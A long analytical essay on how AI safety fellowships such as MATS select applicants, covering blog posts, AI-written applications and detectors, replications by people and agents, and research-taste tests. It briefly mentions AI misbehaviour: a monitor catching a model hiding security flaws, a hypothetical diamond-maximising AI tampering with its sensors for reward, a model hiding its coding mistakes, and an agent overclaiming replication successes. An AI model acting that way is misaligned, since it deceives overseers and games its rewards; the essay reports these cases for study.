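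An essay contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a rough idea of how far readers' votes can be trusted. The blogger philosophybear compared the votes with rankings by AI judges and found that four of the readers' top five essays were also in the judges' top five. The AI judges ranked the other one 19th. It was about early-stage clinical trials, and philosophybear speculates that it did well with readers because the blog's author is a doctor and many readers have a medical background. Some entrants' friends also vote for them, against the rules. The overlap suggests that votes reflect something about the writing, though that quality could have little to do with research.

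*Getting Claude to rank the Inkhaven bloggers* describes an attempt to do without votes. Inkhaven is a residency where people publish a post every day for 30 days. The writer gave Claude eight posts at a time to put in order, then combined the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the system used to rank chess players. The model gives each competitor i a strength s, and the chance that i beats j is

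P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A competitor with a strength of 3 would therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. A writer's friends and large audience don't directly affect this ranking. But the prompt told Claude that the audience was mostly LessWrong regulars and similar people, which may have steered its choices towards what they like. Applicants could also learn to write for Claude, as they can for voters.

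Close reading is biased towards fluent writers, who can make an ordinary idea look deep. A software engineer might spend a year making experiments run ten times faster and have nothing to publish except a dull technical note. A programme that expected every applicant to have a blog would lose people like this. Posts, like credentials, are safer to use for advancing applicants than for rejecting them.

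### Why cheap writing tells selectors less

The effort behind an application can be informative even when the text isn't. Suppose a detailed answer about a mentor's research takes the philosophy graduate one hour, but would take someone who has never read about alignment ten hours. If both think the chance of an interview is worth five hours, only the graduate writes the answer, and the mentor can learn something just from receiving it. Once a language model can write the answer in two minutes, both applicants send one. This argument is a version of the signalling theory that the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973.

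In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the idea on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored each written proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it engaged with the particular job.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less. In the last four months of the data, it helped only as much as bidding $15 less. Workers who got the job with a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher had also been 5 percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating, but that link later disappeared.

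The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences. People who used the website's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for everyone before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to get higher scores in the earlier period, but lower scores when they used the AI tool.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market where proposals carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These simulated effects arise partly because employers choose cheaper workers when they can't judge quality. MATS pays its full-time fellows the same weekly stipend, so it wouldn't lose good applicants to cheaper ones. But if written applications carried no information, its selectors would have to rely on other evidence.

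Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have done this. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website when it introduced the AI tool in April 2023 for workers on certain membership plans. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from it. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Selectors who stop trusting essays could likewise give more weight to papers and famous referees, which would disadvantage candidates without them.

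These results apply only partly to blog posts. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half on a proposal, so it mainly showed that they had bothered to read the job description. A good post takes much longer, and a mentor can check whether its argument is right. But a language model can now supply the question, the objections and the replies, so a correct argument is weaker evidence about the person who posted it. A post from 2021 doesn't have this problem, which gives an advantage to people who were already writing then.

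The doubt extends beyond essays. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Tom MacWright, who describes job applications that lead to AI-generated portfolios and then to AI-generated code, and complains, "I don't know anything about these people." Selectors would have the same difficulty with a replication produced by an AI agent.

### AI-written text in MATS applications

For summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%, had at least one answer that Pangram scored at 0.9 or higher, where 1 means AI-generated with high confidence. The share varied widely between parts of the form. The table below combines similar questions.

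| Part of the application | Texts checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Writing samples | 685 | 9% |
| Theory of change (how the applicant's work would reduce AI risk) | 1,977 | 22% |
| Empirical track questions | 1,588 | 35% |
| Policy & Strategy track questions | 407 | 43% |
| Technical Governance track questions | 347 | 51% |

Writing samples probably did best because many people sent something they had already written for other readers. The high figures for policy and governance are awkward because writing is closest to the job itself in those fields. SPAR, for instance, says it values well-honed writing in its policy projects.

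Almost everyone answered the theory-of-change question. Streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 people whose answers Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers looked entirely human. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 7 percentage points. If streams had ranked flagged applicants at the 9.7% rate, they would have ranked about 20 more of them.

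It is much harder to tell why they didn't. Reviewers may have recognised AI writing and marked it down, or people who let a model write their answers may have had less to say. MATS acknowledges that its data can't separate these explanations, but then refers to "the current implicit penalty", which assumes the first. It makes the same mistake in its overview.

Among 765 Empirical-track applicants who reached stream review, Pangram scores had almost no correlation with the composite score (−0.03), yet people with more AI-like text were still slightly less likely to be ranked (AUC 0.55, interval 0.51 to 0.59). Weaker composite scores therefore can't explain much of the remaining gap. Mentors may have disliked the style, or noticed thin content that the composite score didn't reflect. MATS could test this by having a model rewrite some human answers without changing their content, then asking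 reviewers to grade one version of each answer without telling them which it was.

Detectors also make mistakes. MATS warns that Pangram may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly only for editing. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) reports results from another detector, GPTZero, on 6,000 essays sent to an American medical school. GPTZero rated 12.3% of personal statements from 2023–24 as more likely than not to involve AI, but also 2.7% of those from 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. If its error rate stayed the same, about one in five of the statements it flagged in the later year were human work.

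Errors add up when applicants answer several questions, as they do at MATS. If a detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of honest answers and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 8% of honest applicants who wrote three answers each. GPTZero also scored essays by medical applicants who needed a visa as more AI-like than those by US citizens. The visa applicants may have used AI more, or GPTZero may have scored their English incorrectly. The researchers advise schools not to use detectors on individual applications.

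### Rules on using AI

MATS's analysis recommended a clearer policy on AI use, and the programme now has one. For winter 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells applicants not to use language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test allows it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify applicants. Its research-taste test already had a "Cheated" label for misuse of AI tools, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*.

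Nanda takes nearly the opposite approach in the separate process and strongly recommends that applicants use language models for both writing and coding. The aim is to see how well people do research with the tools they would really use. Applicants remain responsible for the result, and Nanda rejects documents that read like "LLM slop".

Anthropic relaxed its rules on using AI in job applications during 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In February its job postings discouraged candidates from using AI because it wanted to see how they communicated without help. By July candidates could use Claude to polish materials they had drafted themselves, but not in take-home tests unless instructed. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks candidates to use AI to refine their ideas, not replace them. UCAR, an American atmospheric research organisation, takes a similar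 position in its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Tools in Application Materials*. Applicants may discuss ideas with a model or have it proofread, as they might with a colleague, but it shouldn't write the whole answer.

The University of Cambridge bars postgraduate applicants from using AI in personal statements or CVs, even to improve their English, but allows it in research proposals if they acknowledge what it generated. The distinction makes some sense, because a personal statement is supposed to show what the applicant thinks and how they express it, whereas researchers will keep using AI to develop proposals after they are admitted. The ban on language help is harsher, since it leaves people writing in a second language at a disadvantage that AI could easily reduce.

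Applications can become harder to judge even when applicants may use AI only for polishing. nielsrolf, a LessWrong user, reviewed more than 100 applications in a week under rules that allowed AI polishing if applicants disclosed it. Almost all of them had used Claude, which called nearly everything "genuinely interesting", and nielsrolf came to read such phrases as noise. nielsrolf called the policy a mistake and said that next time the instructions would warn people that AI writing dilutes their thoughts and makes them sound like 50 other candidates. The applicants may not have gained much from the polishing either. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

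A ban has the opposite problem, since honest applicants obey it and others may not. The medical applicants of 2023–24 had to certify that AI had not written their essays, but the share that GPTZero flagged still rose more than fourfold. Lermen suggests a test without internet access or language models, with questions such as why training might lead an AI to seek power. Someone who replied thought people could easily game these questions, presumably by memorising good answers.

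Memorising is less useful in a conversation about the applicant's own writing. A mentor could ask the philosophy graduate which objection was hardest to answer, or what would change if test prompts and real ones looked identical. Someone who had thought the argument through should be able to answer such questions even if Claude had tidied every sentence. In summer 2026, 519 applicants drew interest from a stream. Questioning each of them for ten minutes would have taken about 87 hours, or less than an hour for each of MATS's 100 mentors.

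## Replications and open-source contributions

A replication is a manageable first project for a newcomer without a supervisor. The original authors have already chosen the problem and designed the experiment, and the newcomer can check their own result against the published one. But a selector usually learns little from a replication about how well the newcomer chooses problems.

### Four kinds of work

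*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reproducing a result by running the original code from replicating it by writing the code again. The 2026 reproducibility track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also covers tests of whether a result generalises and work on research tools.

Suppose a paper reports that a small model, used as a monitor, catches 90% of a larger model's attempts to hide a security flaw in code. The software engineer from the earlier examples could run the paper's code and get 89%. The engineer could instead rebuild the monitor from the paper alone, deciding details the paper omits, such as how many honest programs the monitor may wrongly flag. The engineer could also try the monitor on flaws written by a different model, where it might catch only 60%, or add a feature to a shared library so that other researchers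 can test their own monitors.

| Kind of work | Abilities it shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning released code | Getting unfamiliar software to work, reading results carefully | Understanding the method, writing it, choosing the problem |
| Rebuilding a result from the paper alone | Implementing a method, debugging, noticing what the paper leaves out | Designing an experiment, choosing the problem |
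| Testing the result on other models or data | Seeing which change would threaten the claim, interpreting a surprise | Coming up with the claim; implementation, if the code already exists |
| Contributing to a shared tool | Writing code that strangers can use, fixing faults, knowing what researchers need | Forming a hypothesis and testing it |

A newcomer who fails to match the published number hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Raff, who reproduced only 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. A careful account of a failure can therefore be better evidence than a match. Both are hard to publish, though. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now the NeurIPS track, accepted 16 papers this year.

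### Advice from the late 2010s

In the late 2010s, replication was standard advice for software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advised them to pick a subfield, read a few dozen papers and reimplement some of the subfield's basic algorithms. It expected this to take at least 200 hours. Its guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), describes how Daniel Ziegler spent about six full-time weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers and spent two to ten days on each algorithm. Ziegler then got a job on OpenAI's safety team, but was already a strong programmer and had chosen what to study on the advice of the team's leader, Dario Amodei.

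In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes reproducing a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind that showed how to train an agent from human feedback instead of a programmed reward. Rahtz planned to spend three months of spare time on the project, but it took eight. Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. The project used 442 hours on graphics processors and cost about $850, not counting labor.

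Rahtz took a couple of months to find one mistake. The system sent its observations to two training loops, and Rahtz had forgotten to rescale them for one. The accuracy figures looked fine, but training improved a lot when Rahtz fed in the difference between successive video frames, and Rahtz stopped to ask why. Subtracting frames removed the background, which suggested the scale of the inputs was the problem. Later, settings that had seemed to work turned out to succeed in only one run out of three.

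After the replication, Rahtz felt much better at engineering but not much better at research, because the harder part of research is finding ideas that are both interesting and feasible. A mentor reading the account might see more improvement in research, because Rahtz learned to think for days before starting a ten-hour run and to follow up small anomalies, and both habits are part of research taste.

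### A replication that became a paper

An early replication of work on sparse autoencoders shows more of what a junior researcher can do with someone else's idea. A language model represents what it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, and gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f. Training minimises

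‖x − Df‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many features at once. The columns of the dictionary D are the feature directions, and α sets the strength of the second penalty.

In late 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that this method could recover features they had planted in simulated data. It struggled on real language models, though results in a later update looked promising for extremely small ones. Conjecture didn't release the code. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs rebuilt the simulated experiment and published their version. Sharkey answered their questions, and another researcher supplied some of the code that generated the data. Within about two weeks they had repeated the work on a small language model that they had trained themselves in about nine hours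 on four graphics cards. The model's internal representation had 32 dimensions, compared with 16 in Conjecture's.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they needed an indirect check. They trained dictionaries of different sizes and measured how well each one agreed with a larger one:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

This measure matches each of the n features dᵢ in the smaller dictionary to the most similar feature d′ⱼ in the larger one, then averages the similarities. A value of 1 means every dᵢ has an exact match. On simulated data, agreement was high when the dictionaries had found the planted features.

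Cunningham and Riggs reproduced all of Conjecture's core results. They found many more features than the activations had dimensions, and the similarity scores fell into two clear groups. A simulation by Robert Huben, who was helping them, showed that the lower group, at about 0.25 to 0.4, was roughly what random directions would produce.

They also explained why Conjecture's original graphs of agreement against dictionary size and α had diagonal stripes. The code divided the penalty by the dictionary size, so doubling the size meant doubling α to get the same effect. When they removed the division, the stripes became vertical, and one value of α worked for every size.

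The larger dictionaries never settled on a fixed set of features, and longer training helped only slowly. On Cunningham and Riggs's measure, the better features were spread over about 85 of 128 neurons, compared with 82 for a random direction, although they had thought each feature might involve only a few. The features looked meaningful to a human reader, but Cunningham and Riggs said they hadn't yet tested whether these were easier to interpret than single neurons or the output of simpler methods. They asked for a few thousand dollars to find out.

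The eventual paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Huben, Riggs and Sharkey were co-authors, so the replication led to a collaboration with one of the people whose work it repeated. MATS lists Cunningham as the fellow on the paper and counts 1,062 citations. Cunningham later joined Anthropic, where Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had used the same approach on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

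The replication probably didn't help Cunningham get into MATS, because the two were already preparing for the programme when they posted the first part. But a mentor who read it would have learned a lot about them. Tracing the stripes to a line of code took curiosity, and the comparison with random directions was a good test. They also chose a good idea to replicate, because it was promising, the code was missing and the experiments needed few resources.

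It is harder to say whether they had picked the right research direction. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues later tested sparse autoencoders as a way to detect concepts in a model's activations, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. But Anthropic fellows were still developing new versions of the autoencoders in June 2026, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

Later replications of the same work are weaker evidence, because there is less left to work out. Neel Nanda published code and trained autoencoders with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. *Interpretable Analysis of Features Found in Open-source Sparse Autoencoder (partial replication)* describes a project that a newcomer did during a 14-week mentorship, searching an existing autoencoder for features like those Anthropic had reported. One of the project's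 stated aims was to "signal robust understanding". The project was a sensible way to learn, but the newcomer didn't have to train anything or guess at missing details.

### A contribution to a shared tool

In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, then a MATS fellow, released trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. Within a day a reader found a mistake in the code. Some features in an autoencoder never activate. Bloom had used a method meant to give these dead features an extra training signal, but the code replaced negative inputs with zero before taking an exponential. A dead feature's input is always negative, so the result was always exp(0) = 1, which provided no information about how to change that input during training.

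*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) reports that its method hadn't been working as intended, though the autoencoders were still quite good. Bloom announced the error at the top of the post, then retrained with parts of the method changed. A correction like this can show a selector how someone handles a public mistake, which a polished paper rarely does.

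According to MATS, Bloom also wrote SAE Lens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and now leads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Later MATS fellows have added new methods to SAE Lens. Other researchers' use of a tool is better evidence than the number of changes someone has made, because anyone can submit fifty small corrections. But such use still doesn't show whether the person can form a hypothesis and test it.

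### What AI agents have changed

AI agents can now do much of the work that made replications impressive. They do best at rerunning code. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun code that is known to work. Rebuilding a paper without its code is harder. The best agent scored 21% on PaperBench, OpenAI's test of this, when it was released in 2025.

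Salunkhe and colleagues used messier material. They asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using whatever the original authors had released. A separate model graded the attempts from logs and outputs, without using the agents' own verdicts.

| What the original authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
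| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

A replication attempt cost about $12 on average. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best current agents would probably do better than those tested. Training specifically for replication also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it hadn't seen.

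*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) tested stronger models on 93 papers from other sciences, such as photonics and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra did best but fully reproduced only 13. It averaged 73% for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but 53% for validation (analysing the output and showing that it supported the paper's claim).

Reproducing a paper's reported numbers is much weaker evidence of skill or effort than it was in 2018, as is a polished essay. Selectors therefore have to look at the parts of a replication where the applicant's own judgement still makes a difference.

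Spotting a hidden assumption used to be one of the best signs of understanding, but agents are becoming good at it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 87 papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers checked 120 of them and judged only 1.7% to be wrong. An agent today might need only minutes to find the division that caused Conjecture's stripes. An assumption that the paper and the code share is harder to notice. In the monitoring example, every hidden flaw might have come from the same prompt, teaching the monitor to recognise only one kind of flaw. An agent might find this too, but the applicant would have to think of asking it to look.

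Designing the decisive check is currently stronger evidence. The monitor might be reacting to the larger model's coding style and not to the flaws. The engineer could test this in an hour by showing the monitor clean programs by the same model. If it flags those just as often, the 90% is little evidence that it detects flaws. Agents often skip such checks. In 63 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues studied, the agent's main failure was writing the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10. People may not keep this advantage, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 scored only 45% on validation in Wu and colleagues' test.

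Selectors can probably learn the most from what a candidate chose to replicate. In summer 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers, and that some supposed refutations were wrong. Other participants found real problems, including experiments that were too short to reveal a later failure.

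Some correct findings were unimportant. In one *Falsification logbook*, an entrant tested six claims from a paper and declared them all false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's figures. The paper had reported a 45% fall in performance on harder problems, and the entrant calculated 35%. The figure needs correcting, but models still did worse on harder problems. An applicant with good taste would have looked for a claim that might be wrong and that other research depends on.

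Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) offered special prizes for the best negative result and for the best work combining people and agents. Entrants for these prizes had to publish their agents' working records, and Hugging Face staff read the logbooks before confirming winners. A fellowship could ask applicants for the same records to see whether the applicant or the agent thought of the important check.

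### Whether replications predict later research

No fellowship, funder or employer seems to have published a measurement of how well replications or open-source contributions predict later research. MATS counts open-source projects in an applicant's favour, but its published models of mentor ratings have no separate score for them or for replications. The stories of Ziegler, Cunningham and Bloom can't substitute for such a measurement, and neither can stories about successful blog posts.

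MATS could start by recording which fellows had done a serious replication before applying, and what kind, then comparing their mentor ratings with everyone else's. If 15% of fellows had done one, MATS would need ratings for about 250 people, or roughly two cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Reviewers would have to ignore the replications during selection, or the comparison would be distorted in the same way as the CodeSignal results.

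## Research proposals and critiques as tests of judgement

Applicants who replicate a paper work on a question someone else chose. To find out whether applicants can choose good questions themselves, mentors ask them to propose a project, criticise published work or assess a research direction. Applicants can answer in a few hours without a supervisor or a computing budget, so people with no papers can compete. But only experts can mark the answers, and they often disagree about which answers are better.

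### What mentors ask

MATS has used such questions since its early rounds. Its summer 2022 application included written answers to each mentor's questions, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. For winter 2023–24, mentors judged applicants mainly on these answers and their previous research, as *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* explains.

Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares set some especially demanding questions in 2022, which *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces. Applicants had to attempt at least one of two long problems:

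1. Choose an existing alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, and describe the training in detail. Take two or three arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Explain what each would mean for the proposal and look for flaws in the argument. Then suggest a change that would get around one of them, and judge whether it would work.
2. Given a computer with unlimited speed and memory, design an AI that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Write detailed pseudocode and list every difficulty.

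The second problem removes two common obstacles, limited computing power and the difficulty of defining human values. Hebbar wanted pseudocode because descriptions in words often hide the hardest part. For example, an applicant might write "reward the AI for each diamond it makes". To turn that into pseudocode, the applicant needs a function that counts diamonds, and may realise that the function only counts what the sensors report. The AI could then get its reward by tampering with the sensors. An applicant who noticed this could do well without solving the problem, because Hebbar told applicants to submit their failed ideas and the difficulties they had found.

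Two other questions tested reading. In one, applicants summarised a long technical post in 100 words and used another 100 to explain what would have to be true for its main idea to work. In the other, they analysed a point from the published debate about whether alignment is likely to fail.

Mentors also ask for research ideas in interviews. One applicant for summer 2024, whom 12 mentors invited to interview, was most often asked for ideas about a question the mentor planned to study, often with follow-up questions to make the ideas more concrete. The written answers may have mattered less. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors, three of whom interviewed them, and received an offer from another mentor whose questions they had skipped.

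Fellows don't always need to be good at choosing problems. For summer 2026, MATS listed a cybersecurity stream whose mentors would assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In its megastream, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. Arthur Conmy, who mentors an interpretability stream, values a good sense of the right next steps, but finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. A mentor like this can make up for a fellow's weak judgement. Someone with an independent grant may have no such mentor, so funders have more reason to test applicants' judgement.

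### Strong and weak answers

Suppose a mentor describes a paper in which extra training reduced how often a coding model hid its mistakes, from 30% to 10%, and asks applicants what they would do next. One applicant would repeat the experiment on five larger models, sort mistakes into six categories and build a benchmark for each. This is all feasible, but it's hard to think of a result that would change anyone's mind.

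Another applicant suspects that the model admits mistakes only because the test questions mention them. This applicant would give the model tasks it often gets wrong, say nothing about mistakes, and check whether its final report mentions any. A model can't hide a mistake it hasn't noticed, so the applicant would show it the same code in a fresh conversation and count only the mistakes it can find. If the model still hid only 10% of them, the applicant would trust the paper more and move on. If it hid 30%, the training had probably taught the model only how to answer one kind of question.

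A strong critique of this paper identifies the assumption about the test questions and explains how much of the claim would still hold if that assumption were false. A complaint that the paper covers one model and a small sample shows less judgement, because the same is true of many papers.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) describe similar faults in their instructions for an AI grader, which drew partly on sessions where experienced researchers graded proposals together. A proposal is weak if it skips the hardest step, pairs a good idea with a generic method, or studies a failure that nobody has evidence of. They consider inventing categories the most damaging habit of language models. They also suggest that a sceptic should be able to answer "What would I do differently based on this result?" The first applicant above would struggle to meet that standard.

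### The MATS research-taste test

In summer 2026, many MATS streams used a two-part research-taste test in which applicants assessed an invented research direction. MATS gave each of the 393 people who took the test a score and a grade.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Drew interest from a stream | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
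| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12% |

The score predicted, with an AUC of 0.63, whether a stream would rank an applicant. The composite score did about as well among the same people, at 0.62, but MATS had used it for shortlisting, and the resulting range restriction lowers that figure.

The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test measures something that the composite misses. Two unrelated signals of this strength should together reach an AUC of about 0.68, and MATS got 0.67 when it combined them. Adding the test raised the AUC by 0.045 over the composite alone, compared with 0.011 from adding CodeSignal. The 95% interval for the 0.045 gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the gain could be due to chance.

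Mentors didn't choose people on the work test alone. Ranked applicants averaged 54.2 and the others 50.4, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. Of the ranked applicants, 49 had the second-highest grade and 26 had the highest.

MATS warns that the AUC is probably too high, because applicants who took the test had better composite scores than those who didn't. This doesn't follow, since the AUC compares test-takers only with each other. A bigger problem is circularity, as with CodeSignal, because streams chose whether to use the test and their mentors probably looked at the scores.

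The 24 applicants whom MATS marked as cheating by misusing AI tools scored almost exactly as well on average as those with the top grade. The score therefore can't distinguish a very good applicant from one who had a lot of help from a language model. If MATS missed ten more cheats with similar scores, they could make up nearly a fifth of the applicants with the top grade. Streams ranked three of the 24, but would have ranked 11 if they had ranked them at the same rate as top-grade applicants. MATS concludes that streams did not rely on the score alone when there was evidence of cheating, but mentors still showed interest in ten of the 24.

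MATS recommends cutting the test to one part because scores on the two parts correlate at 0.64. The first part predicted rankings as well as the whole test did, so this would save applicants time with little apparent downside. But if the parts measure the same thing, that correlation implies a reliability of about 0.78 for the whole test and only 0.64 for one part, so each applicant's score would depend more on luck.

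A separate writing test for policy and governance applicants did worse. Streams ranked 16 of the applicants and left 66 unranked, and both groups averaged 3.2, but MATS's written summary describes the ranked applicants' scores as "visibly higher".

None of this shows that people with high scores do better research, because being ranked reflects only a mentor's choice. The programme finished in August, so MATS could now compare the scores with mentors' ratings of the fellows. Perhaps 70 fellows have a test score, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.33. Range restriction should be mild, because the middle half of ranked applicants scored between 49.9 and 60.1, a range about as wide as the other applicants' (44.7 to 55.2).

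### Whether experts agree on what is good

A mark for a proposal is of little use if another expert would have given a very different one. Baig and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They then recruited ten researchers from MATS and Constellation with six months to four years of experience in AI safety.

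Four researchers scored each proposal in a set of three from 1 to 5. A 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher, a 3 was typical of a MATS or Anthropic fellow, and a 1 was typical of a language model. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked whether each researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

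| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The initial agreement of 53% is barely better than chance. Discussion seems to have helped only when a researcher was confident. Even the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so its 95% interval is at least as wide as 56% to 80%.

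For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. Agreement on these 92 pairs was 77%. This figure applies to clear cases, and one researcher supplied the preferences for 38 of the pairs.

Selectors usually have scores rather than pairs, so it helps to convert agreement into r, the correlation between two raters' scores:

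agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An agreement of 53% gives a correlation of about 0.09, and 68% gives about 0.54. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that there are no ties, and that the pairs are a random sample of proposals. The researchers used a five-point scale and gave many tied scores, and Baig and colleagues left the ties out. Confident judgements aren't a random sample either, so 0.54 applies only to proposals that someone felt sure about. The formula can't sensibly convert the 77%, because Baig and colleagues chose those pairs for their large differences in score.

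If the correlation between raters is 0.09, a programme would need to average the scores of about ten independent raters to get a reliability of 0.5. Few programmes could get that many ratings for each of hundreds of proposals.

Applicants' proposals may be easier to rank, because they probably vary more in quality. One model wrote all 135 proposals in the study, and Baig and colleagues used AI graders and an AI agent to choose the best three of about 80 for each question before polishing them. Of the scores that researchers gave these proposals, 72% were 2s or 3s. When proposals are this similar, differences between raters affect the scores more than differences in quality do. If applicants' proposals were three times as spread out in quality and raters made errors of the same size, the correlation would rise from 0.09 to about 0.47, and agreement from 53% to 66%.

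Some applicants misunderstand the question and others have worked in the field for years, so the quality of proposals could plausibly vary widely in a first round. Such wide variation is less plausible at the end, when a mentor is choosing between the last five people for two places. Proposals are therefore probably better for removing weak applicants than for choosing among strong ones.

Some disagreement is avoidable. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. It found that 37% arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know about earlier work, or was unsure how fully the proposal should answer the question. Clearer proposals and specialist raters would help. In another 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A programme could reduce this by telling raters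 what it wants, though that would hide the disagreement without showing who was right.

The researchers also seem to have rewarded ambition. They tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less feasible (−0.29 to −0.42). Their preferences correlated only weakly with the models' ratings of importance (0.07 to 0.23). These figures come from the clear cases, so one researcher's preferences affect them a lot. If mentors share this taste, applicants who propose a modest experiment they could finish may be at a disadvantage.

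Language models can't yet replace the expert raters. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time on the pairs where people agreed 77% of the time. The other models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' answers, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question.

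AI models can write passable research proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in the first round of project selection for the Anthropic fellowship. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last, and didn't notice that an AI had written either. An applicant with enough judgement to choose the best of 40 could probably submit a middling proposal without writing any of it.

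### Scoring judgement by experiment

The largest group of disagreements (23%) came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Experiments can settle these disagreements, so a test can compare an applicant's judgement with the results instead of with a mentor's opinion.

Experts do surprisingly badly on tests of research judgement. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 natural language processing researchers pairs of ideas from papers in their own areas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each pair, and the majority was right for only 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Using only the best person on each topic gave 60%, but this exaggerates their skill because the best were picked after the results were known.

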